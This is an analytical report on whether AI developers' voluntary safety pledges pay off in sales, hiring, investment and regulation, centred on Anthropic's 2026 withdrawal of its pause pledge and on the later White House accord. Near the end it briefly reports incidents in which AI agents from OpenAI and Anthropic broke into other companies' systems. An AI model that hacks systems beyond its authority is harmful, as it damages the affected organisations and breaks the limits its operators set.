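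Shoppers' willingness to pay for the label varied. When the researchers raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8%, its sales held steady. When they raised the price of the cheaper one by 9%, its sales fell 30% as buyers switched to coffee without a label. Ethical claims can therefore bring in money, but some customers leave quickly when the ethical product costs more. AI pledges differ from Fair Trade labels because AI companies mostly vouch for themselves, while an outside body certifies the coffee. A business would also find it much harder to rebuild its software around another model than a shopper would to switch coffees.

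Other experiments have examined how people react when a company's behavior contradicts its claims. In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) gave participants a company's statement of its social responsibility standards and a report of conduct that conflicted with it, and varied which came first. People who read the statement first thought the company more hypocritical, and this lowered their opinion of its responsibility and of the company in general. In some cases the statement did the company more harm than good.

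Companies almost always make AI safety pledges before the conduct the pledges cover, and this evidence suggests that order makes a later failure look worst. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz also found that abstract statements made in advance led to less perceived hypocrisy than concrete ones. This gives a company that wants to protect its image a reason to promise "responsible development" rather than name the condition under which it will stop, although a concrete pledge is easier to check and so more useful to the public.

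In their third study, the researchers tested an "inoculation" message, which prepares people for criticism of a company before they hear it. The message made the company seem less hypocritical, regardless of the order in which people read the information. Anthropic did something a little like this in 2023 when it wrote that its framework would evolve. But the researchers showed participants the message directly, while many of Anthropic's readers either missed its caveats or didn't think they applied to the pause.

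Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that inconsistency annoys people so much because it involves a false signal. When hypocrites condemn behavior they engage in themselves, the condemnation makes them look better than they are.

In their first study, 619 people online read short stories about possible misconduct, such as an athlete taking banned drugs or a student cheating on an exam. They trusted and liked a character more if the character condemned the misconduct, but only when they weren't told how that character behaved. In a second study, people found it more convincing when someone condemned illegal music downloads than when someone simply said they didn't download music illegally. In a third, people judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied outright about their own conduct.

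The last two studies separated false signals from simple inconsistency. Participants did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it. Hypocrites who admitted to an unrelated fault instead did not get this benefit.

On this theory, the public should mind a secretly broken pledge much more than one a company openly withdraws. Anthropic now recommends safeguards to the whole industry without promising to follow all of them on its own, which is close to honest hypocrisy. That may be one reason the reversal provoked so little anger among people who don't follow AI safety closely. The theory is less favorable to Anthropic's conduct before February 2026, when many people believed in a firm pause and the company didn't correct them. Anthropic may have benefited from that false impression, and its admission in 2026 can't undo that.

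These results may not carry over fully to AI companies. Jordan and colleagues studied judgments of individuals, and people may hold firms to different standards. Neither set of hypocrisy experiments measured whether anyone stopped buying a product they relied on. People can give a company a low score in a questionnaire without giving anything up, but a programmer who stops using the best coding model works at a disadvantage every day.

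### Surveys of trust in AI companies

Most Americans already have little trust in AI companies. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 55% among the roughly 1,000 AI experts Pew also surveyed, so ignorance of the technology doesn't fully explain the distrust.

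By then most of the large American developers had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. Evidently the pledges hadn't won most people over, though trust might have been even lower without them. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, low expectations give a company more to gain from good news. A developer that people see as an exception could benefit from general distrust, which is roughly what happened with Claude in the week of the Pentagon dispute.

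Trust may not depend much on what happens to individual pledges. In yearly surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Google had deleted its list of banned applications and OpenAI had weakened its framework in the months before the 2025 survey. The question covers every business that uses AI, so a developer's broken promise might hardly affect the answers. But any damage these reversals did to confidence in the industry as a whole was too small to stop the rise.

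*Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The survey included no question about whether people would stop using a product if its maker withdrew a safety promise, but what people use suggests that few would. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, and in March 2026, after the worst weekend of publicity in the Pentagon affair, its app still had 60 times Claude's audience.

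## Do safety pledges help companies to hire staff and raise money?

AI developers compete for a small number of leading researchers, and some of them worry about what they are building. A safety pledge might persuade these researchers to accept less money than a rival offers, or to work for an AI developer at all.

The company may keep much of this benefit even if it later drops the pledge, because employees who quit in protest would have to find another job, leave colleagues behind and perhaps give up shares. But people who joined for safety reasons are the most likely to object, and they can do so from inside the company. Recruiting them may therefore make the pledge harder to abandon.

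### Hiring experiments

Researchers studying other industries have tested whether people will accept lower pay if they think an employer does good. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments.

In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Of the 434 workers in the final sample, 342 read about the company's charitable giving and 92 did not. Each then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for one minute of interpreting an image. Burbano set the actual payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had said they would accept it, so anyone who exaggerated risked losing the work. Those who had read about the giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. This 11% difference is weak evidence because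 it was significant only at the 10% level.

The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from earlier jobs. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, but the message about charity reduced that difference by about 6 cents. If AI researchers respond similarly, a pledge would help most with hiring the people companies compete hardest for.

In the second experiment, which involved larger sums, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. It told some applicants, chosen at random, that it sought to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Among the 79 people who made bids, those who saw this message asked for $73 on average, and those who didn't asked for $131. This gap of $58, or 44%, falls to about $30 without the most extreme of the high bids. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers,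 which may have affected the bids too.

The start-up told applicants only what it hoped to do, without committing to anything, yet this seems to have lowered their bids. One reason may be that applicants took it as a sign of how the company would treat them. In the first experiment, workers who interpreted the charity program that way asked for about 4 cents less than those who didn't. A safety pledge might likewise attract engineers who have little interest in AI risk but want to work for an honest employer.

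Hedblom, Hickman and List studied who applies for jobs and how well they then work in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They set up a real data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. The 1,103 people who responded got an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the emails also explained, in four extra sentences, that the company served some charitable clients at cost. The table shows how many people then applied.

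| Hourly pay | Without the charity note | With the charity note |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Overall, the four-sentence note raised applications by 24%. The extra $4, a 36% pay rise, raised them by 32%, so the note's effect was three-quarters as large.

The company hired 170 people to spend ten days recording details of street photographs. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that recruits who had received the note took about 15% less time per photograph than the others and were slightly more accurate. On alternate days, all the workers also saw a reminder that they were working for a nonprofit client. They took about 24% less time per photograph on those days.

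If an employer stopped doing good, the extra effort could fade quickly, because it came on days when workers saw the reminder. But the company would still employ the better workers it had attracted, at least until they left. The experiment didn't test this, because the company never went back on its word. Ten days of data entry are also very different from a career in AI research.

An employer's good works can also make staff behave worse. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, an experiment by List and Momeni with more than 1,500 hired workers, found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer practiced social responsibility. The results fit a theory called moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good in one way allow themselves to do harm in another.

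### Moves between AI companies

Anthropic has been very successful at hiring. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through sources such as LinkedIn profiles, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

The table compares the companies on three other measures. The first column comes from the same SignalFire report and the second from later SignalFire research, which OODA Loop summarized. The third uses figures from the data company Zeki, which Fortune (2026) reported.

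| Company | Staff who stayed at least two years | Engineers hired for each one lost | Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic leads on every measure, but that doesn't show that its pledges are the reason. Any fast-growing company hires many more people than it loses. Size also affects the number of moves between two companies. If one company has five times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch to the other, five will move from the larger company to the smaller for every one who moves the other way.

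Retention is a better guide, but Anthropic's rate is only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's. The comparison is also imperfect, because some people stay for reasons other than loyalty. Fortune (2025) reported in its coverage of SignalFire's figures that Anthropic's rivals were using "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes" to keep their best researchers.

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to the freedom it gives researchers, its culture of debate, flexible work, the popularity of Claude among programmers and the appeal of a "hot new startup". It didn't mention safety. Researchers may also want to work on the most capable models with the best colleagues, whatever the company has promised.

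Amodei was unwilling to match the salaries that Meta was offering, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so people who stayed at Anthropic probably wanted something besides salary, possibly its shares. Anthropic's value rose so much that $1 million of shares in February 2026 could have been worth nearly $4 million by November, before allowing for any new shares the company issued.

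新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported in August that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned staff that more and more people were coming for the money and not the mission. SignalFire (2026) found that the workforces of the leading AI companies increasingly resemble those of large technology firms, especially in sales, marketing and design. A promise to pause probably matters more to a safety researcher than to a salesperson, but company-wide figures don't separate the two groups.

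### Why people left OpenAI

Individual researchers' explanations are more useful here than totals. OpenAI's superalignment team is the best-known example. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team's work and used the pledge to recruit from the start, inviting researchers to apply in the post that announced it.

Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same research. By his account, OpenAI lost him to a competitor partly because it didn't give safety the priority and resources he thought it needed. His motives were mixed, since he also needed computing power for the research that interested him.

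John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic that August and gave different reasons. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. He left Anthropic about six months later. Neither he nor Leike cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when announcing their moves.

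Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take former employees' vested shares. Because Kokotajlo expected to lose his when he refused, his decision is strong evidence that some people in the industry care more about safety than money, though it doesn't show how many do.

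### Anthropic's staff after February 2026

If the pause pledge had kept many people at Anthropic, some of them should have left after the company withdrew it. No wave of public resignations seems to have followed, and well-known researchers kept joining. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined in May. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic in June. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) cited his move as an example of Google's trouble keeping staff. In Zeki's figures, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August went to Anthropic, more than to any other company.

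The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November that the median Anthropic employee had worked there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If so, about half the staff joined after the company dropped the pledge. Anthropic evidently didn't need the pledge to recruit on a very large scale.

That doesn't mean existing staff approved of the change. Many had shares that gave them a strong reason to stay. They also had few better places to go, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pause pledges. When all the leading developers loosen their pledges, each has less reason to fear losing staff to the others.

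*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a revolt by elite researchers at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. But this was in October, more than seven months after Anthropic revised its policy and just after OpenAI's second pause, so the timing doesn't link the revolt to Anthropic's change.

The engineer Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic and publicly explained why. Zarkesh had joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In a letter to former colleagues, published about three months after leaving, Zarkesh wrote of no longer being sure that Anthropic made the world better. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) is about the letter.

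According to Zarkesh, Anthropic once debated whether to work on AI capabilities at all, later decided to keep up with the frontier without accelerating it, and now treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as a goal worth pursuing. Zarkesh thought that people who believe they will use AI better than their rivals start to see racing ahead as a good deed. They then find it very hard to approve decisions that might leave the company behind, and easy to justify concessions on safety.

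This resembles moral licensing, except that here people justify the racing itself as good. The letter is one former employee's view, but Zarkesh still considers Anthropic's founding intentions sincere, which makes the letter harder to dismiss as a grudge.

### Did people choose jobs because of the RSP?

After the February revision, a critic said people had relied on the pause pledge when making career decisions, and Karnofsky asked for specifics. So far, no named person appears to have said publicly that they joined Anthropic because of the RSP's pause pledge and would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Zarkesh comes fairly close, but joined because of the company's founding aim of putting powerful AI in the hands of people who understood the risks and would make sacrifices to reduce them.

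A different employee did connect the RSP to a career decision. This person joined in 2021 and kept a written list of possible reasons to quit, which came to include a "severe or willful violation" of the RSP and misleading the public about it. The RSP didn't exist until 2023, so it can't have been a reason for joining, but it became a condition for staying. That condition may not have covered the February revision, since Anthropic used the policy's own procedure for changing it. Another forum user asked the employee what would count as a violation if the revision didn't.

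Only people who joined between September 2023 and February 2026 could have taken a job because of the pause pledge while it was in force. If Kedrosky's estimate is right, they make up at most about half of the current staff, plus anyone who joined in that period and has since left. The pledge may have influenced some of them indirectly. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has recommended roles at Anthropic, and people who trust such advice may never read the policy.

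The lack of named cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because people seldom publish their reasons for accepting a job, and current employees risk a lot by saying their employer misled them. Some former employees had also signed agreements not to criticize Anthropic, though the company said in 2024 that it wouldn't enforce them.

The RSP probably swayed some decisions. Anthropic hired many people who cared about safety while its employees were presenting the policy as a firm commitment, and in the hiring experiments, much vaguer statements changed what applicants did. But nobody has shown that the RSP swayed many decisions. Anthropic could investigate this better than any outsider by checking whether safety researchers became less likely to accept its offers after February 2026. SignalFire put the company's overall acceptance rate at 95% in January 2026.

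### Early investors

Anthropic's first big investors included people who were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led a $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. All three invested before the RSP existed, so they can't have relied on it and had to judge the founders by their reputation and private statements. A critic of the company reported that both Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh came away thinking Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities.

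Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation, because prominent AI founders have no trouble finding investors. He believes the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, the founders' reputation for caring about safety gave them a wider choice of investors but didn't help them raise more money.

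Tallinn has a personal stake in this argument, since critics accuse him of helping to start a dangerous company. But several other groups that left OpenAI raised venture capital easily, which supports his view. He says the effect on hiring is unclear to him, though he finds it plausible that Anthropic recruited some of its first staff by pointing to investors who shared their concerns. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also worries about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signaling approval of Anthropic's plans. Tallinn says the same concern made him hesitate.

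Later investors gave Anthropic far more money. Few of them were known for worrying about AI risk, and they still bought shares after the company withdrew its pause pledge.

Large investors can also make pledges harder to keep. When Anthropic was considering money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei acknowledged that investors who might fund future rounds could gain "some soft power" over the company. He thought Anthropic should take as much money as it could without agreeing to their conditions, and then resist their pressure. That would be harder for a company keeping a promise to stop development, because it may need its investors' patience while it has little progress to show them.

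## Do safety pledges delay regulation or prepare the way for it?

Officials are another audience for safety pledges. If pledges persuade them to delay a costly law, every company the law would have covered benefits, including those that made no pledge.

On the substitution view, voluntary action takes the place of law, because politicians and the public see companies dealing with a problem and turn to other issues. On the preparation view, companies find out which precautions are practical, and legislators then require everyone to take them. The same pledge can do both. If many companies publish safety frameworks, a law requiring them becomes easier to pass, but that law may then weaken the case for a stricter one.

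### Doing just enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a polluting industry that wants to avoid government regulation. The companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organize and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they organize, they and the companies compete to influence what the law requires.

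Citizens campaign for a law only if it would improve on what companies already do by more than the campaign would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would bring citizens benefits worth $100 million and the campaign would cost them $30 million. If the companies do nothing, citizens gain $70 million by campaigning. But if the companies voluntarily provide benefits worth $70 million, a law would add only $30 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The companies have no reason to do more than that. If the campaign would cost $60 million, providing $40 million is enough to prevent it.

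In this example citizens end up with $70 million either way, and the companies avoid both the law and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed that, under certain conditions, self-regulation of this kind leaves nobody worse off once one counts the cost of influencing policy, so pre-empting a law is not always bad for the public. They also found evidence that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led companies to cut their releases of toxic chemicals.

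The good result depends on companies actually providing the $70 million. A factory that has installed new filters will probably keep using them after the campaign ends. An AI company that has only promised to act later can withdraw its promise then, and citizens would have to pay to organize again. They would also need to notice, and the risk an AI safety framework removes is much harder to measure than emissions from a chimney.

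### Do voluntary programs reduce support for law?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested part of this theory in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programs by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

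If AI is similar, one company's framework should do little to hold off regulation, while a joint pledge by all the leading developers could do a lot. A company that wants to avoid a law would therefore have a reason to persuade its rivals to join a pledge.

People may also react this way because they overestimate what the voluntary measure will achieve. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when people were told how little the default would do and the tax was made to seem less costly. If people overestimate safety pledges in the same way, honest information about what a pledge covers would make them less likely to accept it as a substitute for law.

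More than three years of safety pledges from AI companies don't seem to have reassured the American public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is still plenty of support for regulation, though there might be even more without the pledges.

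Pledges may have had more effect on activists. Oliver Habryka, who had pressed Anthropic's staff about its scaling policy, estimates that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into plans built on capability tests and company commitments. He had wanted more people to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast. His figure is an impression, and others in the field think it is too high. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI immediately, so campaigning for it might have achieved even less.

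### The chemical industry's pledge

The best-studied voluntary safety program comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices that its members had to adopt. The program had no explicit penalties for members who fell short.

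*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of a self-regulation program with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The paper concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

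Later research found even worse results for pollution but much better ones for accidents. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that plants belonging to participating companies raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same two economists, estimated that the program cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while neighbors bear most of the harm from pollution. AI companies have also been better at keeping pledges that serve their business.

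Responsible Care did not stop Congress from strengthening the Clean Air Act, including its rules on chemical accidents, in 1990, two years after the program began. The program may have softened or delayed other rules, but studies of pollution and accidents can't show whether it did. They do show why disclosure laws matter, since King and Lenox relied on reports of toxic releases that an earlier law, passed in 1986, required factories to file. Without those reports, outsiders would have had to rely on the industry's claims about its progress.

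### The case that pledges lead to law

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that voluntary commitments are a normal stage in making regulation. The safety practices and technical standards that early airlines adopted through their trade associations later became the basis for federal rules. Trying a practice voluntarily shows legislators that it works and doesn't backfire. Voluntary practices can also affect the law without a new statute, because courts often consider what others in the industry do when deciding whether a company was negligent.

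Karnofsky makes a similar argument based on his discussions with policymakers. In his experience, they care enormously about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without slowing the industry too much, and they find it much easier to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried.

Wildeford also gives reasons to doubt that AI will follow aviation's example. Airlines had decades to develop their standards, while AI models change within months. After a plane crash or a burst dam, people can write better rules, but they might not get that chance after a severe enough AI disaster. Competition also gives companies a reason to drop their commitments before there is a law.

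In July 2023, seven companies accepted the White House commitments, agreeing to test their models for dangerous abilities. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. The first step toward such regulation came just three months later, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pledges remained.

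### What companies did about SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was a more ambitious attempt to turn pledges into law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced it in 2024, argued that it would require large developers to do what they had already committed to do, which was to test their models for catastrophic risks.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping someone build a weapon that kills many people. California's attorney general could have sued them.

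OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although all three had signed the White House and Seoul pledges. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta was especially concerned about the effect on developers who release their model weights. Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, supported the bill.

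Anthropic came to view SB 1047 more favorably after the bill was amended. In July 2024 the company said it would support the bill only with major amendments. It wanted to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the state from penalizing companies for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) leaves out this shift, saying only that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed a far weaker bill.

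Anthropic can say that it helped turn an unworkable bill into a reasonable one, while critics can say that it used its reputation for safety to weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support. The letters are consistent with both accounts. Either way, a company with a strict voluntary policy was wary of letting a state agency judge its precautions.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't argue that the companies' pledges had made the bill unnecessary.

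The episode is therefore weak evidence that pledges pre-empt laws, but stronger evidence that a company's pledge doesn't predict whether it will support a law with similar content. Opposing such a law isn't always hypocritical, because a company can sincerely plan to test its models and still not want to argue in court about whether it tested them well enough. Some of the bill's opponents, including academics and members of Congress, had made no such pledges. But officials shouldn't assume that a company will accept a duty in law because it has accepted the same duty voluntarily.

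### What reached the statute book

In 2025 Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53, which focused on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would formalize practices that the company and many competitors already followed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

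The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The table compares the Code and the two state laws with the companies' own frameworks.

| Common part of company frameworks | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
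|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules for catastrophic risks | Required and public | Required and public | Required; regulators get the full version |
| Thresholds for dangerous models | Company sets them | Company sets them | Company sets them |
| Protection of model weights | Included | Included | Included |
| Outside evaluation | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Usually required |
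| A duty to hold back if the risk is too high | No | No | Yes, but the company judges the risk |

Much of what companies had written for themselves has become law, including the idea of a framework and the thresholds inside it. This is good evidence that pledges prepare the way for regulation. The two states mostly left out the duty to halt development, although METR had found conditions for doing so in eight of twelve company frameworks.

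Karnofsky's argument would explain this gap. By the end of 2025 many companies had published thresholds, but none had publicly halted a model because of one, so legislators had no working example to copy. Lobbying would also explain it, because companies have more reason to fight a rule that could delay their products than one that makes them publish a document.

The history of the bills suggests that lobbying mattered more. Legislators in both states had voted for a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, so the lack of a working example hadn't stopped them. The ban disappeared when the bills reached the governors, whom the industry was lobbying heavily. Hochul also wanted companies to have the same rules in New York as in California.

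The European Code goes further. Its signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A commenter cited this passage in response to Karnofsky's statement that regulation had not come close to requiring a pause in certain circumstances. The commenter had a good point, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so this duty to pause depends heavily on the company's judgment.

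Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later it could drop its pause pledge without changing the compliance framework. The law protected only the parts of voluntary frameworks that legislators had copied into it.

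### Offering pledges in place of law

Companies and governments have sometimes openly proposed voluntary commitments in place of regulation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy suggested that the EU rely on codes of conduct for the most general AI models, initially without penalties. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against binding rules for such models. The EU adopted binding rules anyway.

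OpenAI made a similar offer in its March 2025 advice to the Trump administration, proposing that developers work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. That summer Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with comparable federal rules. Amodei publicly opposed this as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

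Companies and their executives have also spent heavily on elections. In November 2025, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to official records reported by The Straits Times. This spending makes it hard to tell how far pledges explain the lack of federal legislation. Lawmakers who heard from both a company's safety team and its lobbyists may have listened mainly to the lobbyists.

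### The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"

The clearest recent case of a pledge taking the place of a law came on 29 September 2026, exactly two years after Newsom's veto. Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with six of them: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google.

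Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted much of the text. Each company agreed to four things:

- to monitor what its models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, in areas including cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure they don't hack into systems
- to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
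- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- to have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors

Companies already did some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI, for example, has had a board committee on safety since 2024. But outside auditing was new for some companies, and a board committee that receives bad news from an auditor will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know.

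The accord's biggest weakness is its audit standard. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A developer could therefore pass with modest controls that work and do badly with ambitious ones that sometimes fail. None of the four steps defines how dangerous a model has to be before a company must hold it back, so in that respect the accord is less demanding than several companies' own frameworks.

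Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said he might set up a board of about ten people to watch over the industry. But the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If a company broke the accord, the others could complain and the president could criticize the company in public.

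Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus had been "elusive". On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth.

The signatories left room for a law. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The accord could still prepare the way for regulation if companies set up their auditors and board committees and Congress later requires them of everyone. But "over time" sets no deadline, so nobody will be able to say when the stopgap should have ended.

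The accord's timing fits the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett. The threat of regulation had grown after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, and midterm elections were five weeks away. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found the strongest effect when a whole industry took part, and the accord came fairly close, covering most of the leading American developers. Huang told reporters that the companies were "moving together as one". Some experts were unimpressed. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

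But some of the companies had been asking for more regulation than they got. Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Amodei wanted such evaluators to have the kind of access employees have. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

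That supervision is the important part. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behavior on their own. Someone has to require companies to fix those problems. An industry testing body without that power could become another substitute for law, however good its tests.

The accord doesn't show which motive was stronger, because a company would have signed it whether it wanted to avoid regulation or wanted regulation and accepted what the president was willing to offer. Each company's response to the FRONTIER Act will be better evidence, because the company can support or oppose a duty that its rivals would share.

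### What officials learn from a dropped pledge

Until Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026, a legislator could cite the company's policy as proof that a leading developer was prepared to accept a duty to pause. Lobbyists could then point to the withdrawal and argue that even a cautious developer found such a duty unworkable. A dropped pledge can make a strict law look less practical, but it can also make one look more necessary, because it shows that companies can abandon voluntary commitments.

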